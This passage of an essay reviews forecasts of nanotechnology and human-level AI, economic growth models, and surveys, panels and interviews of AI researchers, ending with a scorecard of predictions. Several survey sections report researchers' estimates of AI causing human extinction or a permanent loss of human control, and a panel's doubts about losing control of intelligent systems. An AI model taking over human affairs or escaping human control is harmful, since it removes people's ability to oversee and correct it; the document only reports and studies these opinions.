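x = √(kT / s)

Here kT is the thermal energy at a given temperature, about 4.3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature, and s is the stiffness of whatever holds the part in place. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the part trembles by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a seventh of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. A machine can tolerate that for many purposes, which is why Drexler's supporters want stiff materials.

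But stiffness also depends on size. A part made ten times smaller in every dimension is ten times less stiff. It trembles about three times as far, or 32 times as far relative to its size. Diamond's hardness therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, and Jones expected diamond nanomachines to be "rather floppy". Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle replied that their motors, unlike biological ones, do not need thermal noise to run. Jones agreed in Soft Machines' *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*, but thought this made matters worse, because the motors would still be subject to the noise without benefiting from it.

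Surfaces also become stickier at this scale. When an object shrinks, its volume falls faster than its surface area, so forces between surfaces eventually outweigh forces such as gravity that depend on mass. The van der Waals force, a weak attraction between all molecules at close range, then holds nearby objects together. Proteins are especially sticky, and blood is full of them. Jones asked what would stop them from coating a robot and clogging its gears.

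Freitas and Merkle answered that engineers can coat a surface so that proteins don't stick, and that the gears would sit inside sealed housings. Jones replied that such coatings work fairly well in laboratory glassware but much less well in the body, which soon clears away drug capsules that use them. His objection to the housings was stronger. A computer chip can be completely sealed because only electrical signals have to pass in and out, but a medical robot has to exchange molecules with the blood. It would need ports that let in only the right molecules, and he had seen no convincing design for one. Cells have channels that select particular molecules, which shows that such ports are possible in soft materials but doesn't show how to build one into a rigid machine.

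The third difficulty was friction. A machine loses energy as heat when its moving parts set their own atoms shaking. Freitas and Merkle pointed to superlubricity, which experimenters had demonstrated. If the rows of atoms on two rigid surfaces do not line up, the bumps on one cannot settle into the hollows of the other, so the surfaces slide with very little friction. Jones accepted the effect but asked whether it would still occur in parts small enough to flex. He wanted to see simulations of complete moving machines, a reasonable request because either side could learn from the result.

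Biology makes use of these conditions. Molecules drift at random to where they are needed, proteins stick to partners with matching shapes, and structures assemble themselves as their parts collide. Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes the mechanical alternative, in which systems would move materials along fixed channels rather than rely on diffusion, as most biological systems do. Jones expected useful medical nanotechnology to follow the biological pattern, starting with capsules that carry a drug to diseased cells and respond to the conditions there.

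He admitted that none of his objections proves rigid nanomachines impossible. The Foresight Institute noted that he had written in his book *Soft Machines* that he did not think such machines contradicted any physical law. Freitas and Merkle added that nobody had yet researched diamond nanomachinery intensively, so the lack of results meant little. This is a fair defence of the idea, but it makes a forecast date harder to defend, because a field that has barely started has no rate of progress to extrapolate.

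The two sides disagree less about where to begin than the dispute suggests. In 1981, Drexler proposed starting with proteins, and in AI Prospects' *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* he argues that recent protein-design software has reopened this path. He thinks later generations of machines could move on to harder materials, though he says the chain of developments is still long.

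Jones's argument counts against early dates for uploading minds with robots in the bloodstream, repairing the body cell by cell, and Joy's gray goo. It largely leaves forecasts of thinking machines unaffected, because such machines could run on ordinary chips, unless computers reach their limits before they are powerful enough and need nanotechnology to improve further.

In reply to Kurzweil, Jones also looked up the references, which few reviewers had done. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil forecast that by 2030 nanobots would provide completely convincing virtual reality. He wrote that electronic devices could already communicate with neurons in both directions without touching them, and cited two papers. Jones found that the first did show two-way communication, but only with neurons that the experimenters had grown in direct contact with a transistor. The second showed how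 to attach tiny crystals to neurons and only suggested that future devices might control the cells. This is a serious failing in the forecast, because Kurzweil presented as existing technology something that his sources did not show, although two references chosen by a critic are not a fair sample of a long book.

### Extending the curve

Jones described this as turning "vague possible future impacts into near-certain outcomes", and he credited Nordmann with noticing a more respectable version. Somebody describes a technology that no law of nature forbids, and others say it would be irresponsible not to consider its effects on society. Soon they are discussing how to manage it as though it were on the way, without anyone having to show that it is likely.

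One reader replied in the comments below Nordmann's essay that a small chance of an enormous change is worth some preparation, comparing it to working on nuclear disarmament. The reply is sound, but it requires an estimate of the chance, and showing that something is conceivable doesn't provide one. Nordmann also thought that such discussions distract from technologies that already cause problems.

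Nordmann's essay concentrated on the growth curves behind singularity forecasts. One example came from research on devices that send signals from the brain to a computer. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could send 40, or five letters a minute. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 such communication would be as fast as speech.

Two measurements cannot support this conclusion, because linear and exponential growth both fit them exactly. If the rate grows by the same amount each year, it reaches 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters, but if it multiplies by 20 every four years, it reaches 1.4 million bits a minute, or about 179,000 letters, roughly 200 times as fast as speech. Nordmann added that the user has to concentrate hard to send each bit, and that faster electronics would not remove this limit. Researchers would first have to learn much more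 about how particular thoughts correspond to brain activity.

He accepted that Moore's law had been remarkably successful, but thought its success was partly the industry's own doing. Chip makers had adopted the law as a plan and spent vast sums to keep to it. This is a good reason not to extend the curve to medicine or brain science, where no industry can meet a target just by spending money. It is a weaker objection to Kurzweil's long curve for computing, which starts decades before anyone had such a plan.

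Nordmann also doubted that technology as a whole was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent in that time. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less change. But that fall left only a fifth of the original deaths to prevent, so later medicine could not save as many children however fast it improved. A reader who expected to agree with him tried the same exercise for the years since 1957 and listed well over a hundred changes. Such lists depend too much on what the writer happens to count.

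Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, offered better data at the Singularity Summit of September 2007. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reports that he said world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year over the past century, and that neither this growth nor the rise in life expectancy showed any sign of speeding up. (The 1.6 per cent is probably growth per person, since total output grew faster.) Norvig also gave an example of a forecast that was far too timid, a 1986 novel by Arthur C. Clarke in which people 1,500 years from now have a search system much worse than Google's was by 2007.

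Kurzweil, who joined by video, replied that his claims about acceleration mostly concerned information technology. He added that output figures do not reflect how much products have improved. An Apple II computer cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, while a far more capable iMac cost $1,149.

The second point shows that official figures may understate growth. But the understatement would have to increase over time to hide an acceleration, and one comparison of computers can't show that it did. The point also doesn't apply to life expectancy, which statisticians measure in years rather than dollars. Norvig's objection about life expectancy bears directly on Kurzweil's hope of living indefinitely, because for people to escape death from ageing, medicine would eventually have to add at least a year of remaining life for every year that passes.

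Kurzweil's first point, that only information technology is accelerating, is his best defence, but it is also a concession, because it means rapid change in other fields has to wait until computers can do the work that now holds them back. The reader with the long list made much the same point, that the history of technology is only supporting evidence and the real question is whether people can build a machine that improves itself. Norvig and Nordmann give good reasons to distrust curves for medicine and the economy, but those reasons do little to weaken the forecast for computing power.

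Nordmann ended by saying he thought scientists are sceptical of extraordinary claims in their own disciplines but have to take much on trust from others, especially in large projects that need an exciting vision to attract funds. An engineer may trust a neuroscientist about brains, while the neuroscientist trusts the engineer about chips. If he was right, the support of many specialists can be worth less than it seems, because each has checked only the part of the forecast in their own field. The same applies to doubters, who may also be judging most of the forecast from outside their field.

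### Jumps in the growth rate

Hanson agreed with Norvig about the data. World output grew quite steadily from 1950 to 2003, and he saw little sign that innovation had been speeding up. But he divided economic history into eras, each with its own doubling time, and thought long periods of steady growth had ended abruptly before.

| Era | What grew | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
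|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Human population | About 250,000 years | None given |
| Farming | Farming population and world output | About 900 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | World output | About 15 years | About 60-fold |

The first figure comes from two rough estimates. The population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million in 2 million years, which is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years or so. If another change brought a speed-up between the last two, today's doubling time would shrink to somewhere between:

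15 years / 60 = 3 months

15 years / 250 ≈ 22 days

The essay in IEEE Spectrum gives "a week to a month" instead, which does not follow from a doubling time of 15 years. An earlier estimate by Hanson, quoted by Treder (2005) in *Next Big Thing*, may explain the difference. Hanson estimated that the industrial economy was still approaching its true doubling time of about six years. Dividing six years by 60 and by 250 gives 37 days and 9 days, close to the printed range. But on that estimate, the industrial economy grew 150 times as fast as the farming economy, so 60 would no longer be the right figure for the smaller jump.

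Whichever numbers he used, Hanson needed a cause powerful enough to produce such a jump. He argued that improving a single industry would not be enough, since even radical nanotechnology would mainly cheapen manufacturing, which made up around a tenth of American output. Human labour was different because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes on wages, and people are the one input that factories can't produce faster.

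A standard formula in economics shows why this matters:

Output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is the amount of labour, and A is the level of technology. If a country doubles K while L stays the same, output rises by only 26 per cent, because the same number of people have to operate twice as many machines. If machines can also do the work of people, the country can double K and L together, and output doubles. It can then use the extra output to build more of both.

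Hanson's favourite candidate was the copied brain. The first copy might cost billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands, and each would arrive fully trained. He gave three reasons why growth would accelerate. People could make machine workers much faster than they can raise and educate children, which he thought could double or quadruple the growth rate by itself. The cost of these workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing, which had been dropping much faster than the economy grew. And as the economy grew faster, people would use more computers and put more effort into improving them, so the cost of computing would fall even faster.

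He also answered the objection that machines have replaced workers for centuries without causing explosive growth. Until now, a machine that took over one task usually made the remaining human tasks more valuable. The car ruined saddle makers but raised the pay of machinists and designers. Tasks that only people can do therefore hold back growth, however cheap the rest become. If machines reached roughly human ability in every area, a small further improvement would let them take over many tasks at once, leaving very few to slow growth.

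The mechanism is plausible, but it supports a smaller jump better than the one Hanson calculated. Quadrupling the growth rate cuts the doubling time from 15 years to about four. If the cost of machine workers halved every 18 months, the economy's doubling time might fall towards 18 months too. The third effect would have to speed up growth another sixfold to reach three months, and about 25-fold to reach 22 days. Hanson gave no calculation showing that it would. An economy that doubles in 22 days also has to double its power stations, mines and factories in that time, and better thinking can speed up that construction only so much.

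The historical pattern is too short to fill the gap. It contains only two jumps, 250-fold and 60-fold, which differ by a factor of four. Even if a third jump were certain and its size followed the same unknown rule as the others, the chance of it falling between the first two would be only one in three, because each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one. The 250-fold figure is also uncertain. If the foraging population had started at 100,000 instead of 10,000, the jump to farming would have been about 420-fold.

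Hanson suggested two earlier eras, the growth of animal brains and, before that, the growth of the universe, but called them very speculative. They add little, since the expansion of the universe and the output of an economy have no known common cause. He also tried to estimate the date of the next change by counting doublings. Foraging lasted nine doublings, farming seven and industry ten so far, which would make the next change overdue. If industry instead lasts 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, the change would come in about 2075. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take until about 2098, so the 2075 date again depends on a shorter doubling time. Counting doublings is a poor guide to the date because it gives such different answers.

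He was more cautious than the magazine made him look. On his weblog, Overcoming Bias, he said that the printed opening was too bold. In it, he expects a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but in his last draft he wrote only that one may come. He also wrote in the essay that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue and foolish to ignore the ones we have. That is a fair claim, since two past jumps show that a long run of steady growth, like the one Norvig described, does not rule out a sudden change.

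Hanson's argument is about what would happen after machines could do most human work, and it gives no independent reason to expect this by 2029 or 2040. It doesn't require copied brains, although he thought they were the best chance of reaching that point within a century. Any machine as capable and as cheap to copy would have much the same effect, so Horgan and Jones could be right about brains without refuting him.

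Hanson also did not share Kurzweil's hopes for what would follow. He expected machine workers to multiply faster than the economy, and their wages to fall to the cost of power, spare parts and a tiny body. If machines took over every task, most people could no longer live on their wages. Hanson expected people to live comfortably on the returns from property instead, because the whole economy would be growing so fast. But people who own no property would receive no returns, so this depends on who owns the machines or on governments sharing out the proceeds, as Moravec had suggested when he wrote about taxing the robot industries.

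## Surveys, a learned society's panel and interviews with researchers

Almost all the judgements described so far came from people picked by an editor or organiser, and the shows of hands at Stanford came from whoever attended. Surveys can represent the field better if they put the same questions to everyone on a list of researchers. A learned society and several interviewers also tried to find out what people in the field thought, and their results do not always match those of the surveys.

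### The vote at Dartmouth

In July 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark the anniversary of the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Every living participant in that workshop attended, along with other prominent researchers, a few theoreticians and some graduate students on American military research grants. Attendees answered multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom later obtained them and printed a selection in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

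One question was about the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 23 chose a date within fifty years, 50 chose a later date and 50 chose "never". Kurzweil's date for a machine passing the Turing test was then 23 years away and Moravec's date for human-level robots was 34 years away, so about four fifths of the voters seem to have rejected both forecasts.

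The wording probably made the result look more negative than it was, because "every other aspect" is a very high standard. Someone who expected machines to do all paid work, but never to grieve or fall in love, could reasonably vote "never". The organisers also asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Of 89 voters, 44 chose fifty years or less. About half the voters expected the necessary knowledge by 2056, while fewer than a fifth expected the complete machine by then.

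The two results are compatible, since building a machine takes longer than learning how to build it, and thought is only one aspect of intelligence. But Kurzweil's critics and supporters could each accurately quote a different figure from the same conference.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both at Oxford, ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They avoided words such as "singularity" that might put people off, and defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine. The table gives the median year for each group.

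| Group | Asked | Replied | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
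| All | 549 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 is the least useful figure in the table because 72 of the 170 replies came from people at the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who were committed to building it. The other three groups all had medians of 2048 or 2050. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, which probably explains why those groups replied so much more often.

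The most-cited authors come closest to what Hofstadter had wanted, a judgement from leading scientists with no particular tie to the subject. Their answers also give a rough idea of how they would have rated Moravec's forecast of 2040, if we assume that the probability rises steadily from 10 per cent in 2024 to 50 per cent in 2050:

10% + 40% × (2040 − 2024) / (2050 − 2024) ≈ 35%

The same calculation gives about 18 per cent for 2029. For that year, Kurzweil forecast only that a machine would pass the Turing test, and Müller and Bostrom thought that a machine able to do most professions would very likely pass it. The most-cited authors should therefore have given Kurzweil's forecast at least 18 per cent. On these figures, they thought both men's dates were probably wrong but not absurd.

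However, 71 of the 100 did not reply. About 15 of those who did expected an even chance by 2050 or earlier, so the true number among all 100 could be anywhere from about 15 to about 86, depending on what the others expected. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised artificial intelligence since the 1960s, said he would not reply because the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of the field's failures.

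Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether many others felt the same. They chose 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups, urged them by personal email to reply, and got three more responses. Two of these came from the group of most-cited authors and gave earlier dates than that group's median. This is slightly reassuring, but the other 25 still didn't answer, and a person with Dreyfus's opinion would be among the least likely to do so.

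Respondents also chose the approaches they thought likely to contribute most to machine intelligence. None of the most-cited authors chose "whole brain emulation", the copying of a brain in software, while 46 per cent of the general-intelligence group did. Kurzweil's less literal plan, to learn the brain's methods and program them, had more support, with 42 per cent across all groups choosing algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience. Only 4 per cent chose robotics, Moravec's field, although 35 per cent chose "embodied systems", which is close to what he was building.

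Some of these answers look careless. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two of the 170 said there would never be even a 10 per cent chance of such a machine. Most of the 30 must have skipped the later question, misread the earlier one or contradicted themselves. Müller and Bostrom also left the "never" answers out of the averages, which affects the dates. Twenty-eight people ticked "never" for the 90 per cent date, and counting them as later than any year moves the overall median past 2075.

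### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest series of surveys comes from the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, dates them in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the third round had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published in leading venues. Respondents to the fourth round answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026.

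Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business article, describes the fourth round. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five major conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. It defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

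The date for an even chance of this has moved closer with each survey, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. It was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024, contrary to the old complaint that artificial intelligence is always about 25 years away. The latest date is only two years after Moravec's, which most voters at Dartmouth had rejected, and it is for a more demanding standard than his.

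The 10 per cent response rate leaves the same doubt as with the most-cited authors. In the 2023 round, most of the groups the researchers could compare replied at similar rates, but that comparison can't show whether people with a particular opinion were less likely to reply. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues where it found people to survey. The replies were more than 18 months old when they were published.

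### How the wording moves the date

The strongest reason to distrust any single date is that the survey's forecast changed with the question. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, instead of every task, respondents put the date for an even chance at 2098.

This is 56 years later than the date for tasks, when it should be no later. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* had reported a larger gap for 2023, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the survey do not know why the gap is so wide, though they think the different definitions and ways of asking contribute to it.

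One plausible explanation is that the word "occupation" brings particular jobs to mind. A researcher who thinks of a midwife or a judge may remember obstacles that "every task" doesn't bring to mind, which would make the later date the more considered one. But the researcher may also think of jobs that people will want other people to do, however good the machines are, and then 2098 isn't a forecast of what machines can do. We can't tell from the survey which of these happened.

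Forecasts also depend on whether researchers are asked for a year or a probability. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year by which a development would have a 50 per cent chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. People tend to give later dates when asked for a probability, so AI Impacts combines the two forms.

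Even the phrase "researchers expect it by 2042" misleadingly suggests that the typical researcher gave that year. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. If they combine them by averaging, and three researchers put the chance of success by 2042 at 90, 30 and 30 per cent, the result is 50 per cent, although two of the three think success by then is unlikely.

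*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a different kind of survey, run monthly by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. The respondents are computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with members of the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly and many questions concern the next few years, the institute can check who was right. Holland had complained at Stanford that long-range predictions always fail, but a panel like this could at least show who predicts well over shorter periods.

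The panel's experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of Americans' working hours by 2030, Portfolio reports, while the median answer from the public was 10 per cent. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of the forecasts. But the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories do. The panel includes economists and other outsiders, who may expect slower progress than the people building the systems, and the heads of laboratories also have products to sell.

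A forecast of working hours in 2030 isn't comparable to a date for machines that match people in everything, so the table compares only the dates from the other surveys.

| Survey | What machines must do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors, 2013 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, published researchers, 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
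| AI Impacts, published researchers, 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| AI Impacts, published researchers, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |

The second row has an earlier date than the first, even though its standard is one of the hardest and the first row's is the easiest. This is partly because researchers in 2024 had seen eleven more years of progress. But AI Impacts got a 56-year difference by changing the question, so the eight-year difference between two groups answering different questions is hard to interpret.

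Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on another poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. The poll asked about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Twenty-three people, about 22 per cent, said that such a system already existed, and only 4 per cent said that nobody could ever build one. The sample is too small to represent the field, but the result shows how much lower the standard is when a definition requires "a wide range" of tasks rather than "every" task.

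Wording also affects how worried researchers seem. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was about 18 per cent. In a different study, more than 4,000 AI researchers named their main concern in their own words, and only 3 per cent named an existential risk. The two results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and still worry more about fake news this year. But a journalist could make the field seem frightened or not, depending on which result they cited.

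Joy's fear was therefore not marginal among researchers by 2024, and some computer scientists had shared it decades earlier. In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists were asked about the risk of machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered that question thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial. Researchers are more evenly divided over Joy's remedy. When AI Impacts asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster progress, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current pace.

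### The association's panel of 2008–2009

Unlike survey respondents, who give their opinions privately, committee members have to agree on what to say in public. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the field's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University.

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including the chairs. They included Tom Mitchell and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon (Moravec's university), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford. Thrun had spoken at the first Singularity Summit. Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec was a member. After several months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of the 25 met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had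 agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

The panel was partly a response to Kurzweil. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, named him as the best representative of the utopian view and mentioned his book *The Singularity Is Near* as one cause of a sense of urgency among non-experts. In its terms of reference, AAAI had asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", which implies that at least some of the worries were myths.

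One of the panel's three groups considered an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion, a coming singularity, and people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

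The panel also recommended research on better methods for understanding and verifying everything a complex system might do, so that it would produce fewer surprises. Some members wanted to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and distinguish different kinds, which they thought would help in judging how likely and how dangerous each one was.

These two recommendations are hard to reconcile. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could estimate its likelihood, the panel had little basis for assuring the public that the likelihood was low. Horvitz and Selman reported no vote, no dates and no detailed argument for the low estimate. Their closest thing to evidence was a remark that AI scientists openly found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. That was a reason to doubt early dates, and Hofstadter had relied on similar evidence in 2007, but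 it was little help in predicting what would happen once machines could do AI research.

The other two groups worked on nearer-term problems, and some of their concerns are still relevant. They warned that criminals and hostile governments might use AI to make malicious software that learns about its victims and acts secretly. They also asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake, and what would happen when machines seemed to care about people but felt nothing. Joy had feared that individuals would misuse powerful technologies, so on this point the panel was closer to his view than its scepticism suggests.

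Four years later, Müller and Bostrom asked the most-cited authors to suppose that high-level machine intelligence already existed, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median for two years was 5 per cent, which agrees with the panel's doubts about an explosion, but the median for thirty years was 50 per cent. Leading researchers could therefore reject a sudden explosion while giving even odds to a slower version of the same outcome, and the panel's statement does not distinguish between the two.

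In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the general feeling in 2009 was that the subject needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings came from outside the field and were perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, by his account, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. This reason was more specific than the one the panel had given for its comfort. The AI Impacts dates later moved in the same direction. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced that Stanford project back to the panel, so the discussion continued even though most panel members had doubted that it was urgent.

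### The association's report of 2025

In March 2025 the association published another report on the future of the field, commissioned by its president, Francesca Rossi. This one also included a survey of the wider research community alongside the committee's opinions, and 475 people responded. About 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches, by building larger versions of existing systems with more data and computing power, would produce artificial general intelligence.

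The question was similar to the one that had divided the Stanford panel, where Moravec called computing power the pacing factor for AI and Holland answered that the field lacked the ideas it needed. Three quarters of the respondents in 2025 were closer to Holland's view. In the Cybernews poll, 52 per cent likewise thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, and 19 per cent thought current methods were enough.

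Neither result contradicts an early date such as 2042. Researchers who think that current methods will fall short may also expect better ones within a few years, especially with so many people and so much money in the field. The 2025 figure therefore reflects only what researchers thought of a method. People have quoted it as evidence that most researchers thought human-level AI was far off, which the respondents had not said.

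The 2025 report is more informative than the 2009 panel because it shows how divided opinion was. But its 475 respondents chose to take part, and they are a small part of a field in which AI Impacts found nearly 20,000 recently published authors.

### What researchers told interviewers

Surveys and committees make people think about a question they might otherwise ignore. For *Machine Intelligence*, a *Forbes* article about the fourth Singularity Summit, Myers (2009) also interviewed Ariel Rabkin, a Berkeley doctoral student in computer science who had stayed away. Rabkin said that human-comparable AI was "really hard" and nowhere close, and that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity. "We don't think about it," he said.

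One student can't speak for a profession, and the association's panel had spent months on the subject that same year. But as he suggests, survey percentages don't show how much thought respondents have given the question. A researcher who has never considered it can still answer "2050", and that answer counts as much as one from a colleague who has thought about it for years.

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College, interviewed researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked. In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, he argued that forecasts like Moravec's brought robotics public attention and prestige. On this view, a field can benefit from a spectacular forecast even if many of its members don't believe it, so their silence about it may not mean that they agree or don't care.

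Geraci had come to the subject from an unusual direction. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise his claim that Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed the structure of their forecasts from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found four common elements:

- a world divided in two, here into mind and body or software and hardware
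- distress at the present state of things, because brains learn slowly and bodies die
- a glorious new world to come, which Moravec called the "Mind Fire", a spread of computation across the universe
- people who enter that world in a new form, by uploading their minds

Kurzweil fits this pattern better than Moravec, for whom uploading was only an option. The resemblance, like Zorpette's comparison with the Rapture, can't show whether a forecast is right. Geraci doubts the forecasts because, as he writes in *Engineering Prophecies*, the leap from robot navigation to godlike machines is greater than its champions usually acknowledge, much as Brown and Duguid had said of Joy's replicators.

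The claim about prestige is easier to test. The forecasts certainly attracted attention, which was part of the reason the AAAI panel met. Whether the field gained prestige is less clear. The panel included some of the best-known people in AI, and they wanted to calm the public and direct its interest to short-term problems. Apparently they either didn't see spectacular forecasts as good for the field's standing or thought the harm from disappointed hopes would be greater. Some of the money also went to groups other than laboratories. Peter Thiel had given more than $100,000 to the Singularity Institute, which ran the summit that Myers attended and charged $498 for a weekend ticket.

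Geraci could reply that a scientist may benefit from a colleague's forecasts while disowning them in public. That is possible, and interviews can uncover it better than surveys because interviewers can ask follow-up questions. But armies and manufacturers had practical reasons to pay for robots anyway. To show that the forecasts caused the benefit, he would need to compare robotics with a similar field that had no forecaster like Moravec, or find sponsors who said the forecasts had persuaded them.

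Syed Mustafa Ali argued that Geraci's analysis misses the history and politics of race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson printed the criticism in the same symposium and praised it. Ali's objection is about whose hopes and fears forecasters express when they write about "humanity", and it does not affect whether the predicted dates are right. It could also apply to the surveys, because a sample of authors from six leading venues includes only people who already have a place in the field.

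Geraci's question about motives also applies to recent interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at two of the companies, put it at about 50 per cent. Nanda's minimum equals the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, although the survey question also covered a permanent loss of human power.

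Palisade admits that its interviewees are not representative. It found them through its own contacts, people with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview, and safety team members are over-represented. In a discussion of whether such warnings are marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers that they should be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

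## How the forecasts and the objections have fared

By October 2026 many of the dates in the two books had passed, and some questions that the Stanford panel could only argue about now have answers. In the table, a claim is "met" if the event happened by the given date, "met late" if it happened afterwards, and "missed" if the date has passed and it still has not happened. A claim that something would not happen is "met" if it had not happened by the given date. Claims with a future date or no date are "undecided".

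| Who | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Factory vehicles steer by three-dimensional maps | 2005 | Met late |
| Moravec | A robot vacuum cleaner maps the house and looks after itself | Before 2010 | Met late |
| Moravec | A general household robot | From about 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec | A home computer reaches 100 million MIPS | Before 2030 | Met, on a generous count |
| Kurzweil | $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations a second | 2019 | Missed |
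| Kurzweil | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Undecided, though models have passed short versions |
| Kurzweil, against Kapor | A machine passes under the rules of their bet | End of 2029 | Undecided |
| Holland | No intelligent machines | Before 2100 | Undecided |
| Horgan | No uploading without the neural code | No date | Undecided |
| Hawkins | No runaway growth in machine intelligence | Ever | Undecided |
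| Brooks, 2008 | No machine matches a person | Before 2030 | Undecided |
| Brooks, 2018 | No laboratory robot can get around almost any American home | Before 2026 | Met |
| Brooks, 2018 | Something new succeeds deep learning as the next big thing in AI | 2023–2027 | Met, on a generous count |
| Brooks, 2018 | Companies sell conversational agents with long-term context | 2025 | Missed, by his own account |

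### Moravec's robots

At Stanford, Moravec expected factory vehicles with three-dimensional maps to appear within five years, and hundreds of thousands to follow. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid to build them. The company sold vehicles that navigated by camera, but they reached factories later than he had forecast and at first in far smaller numbers.

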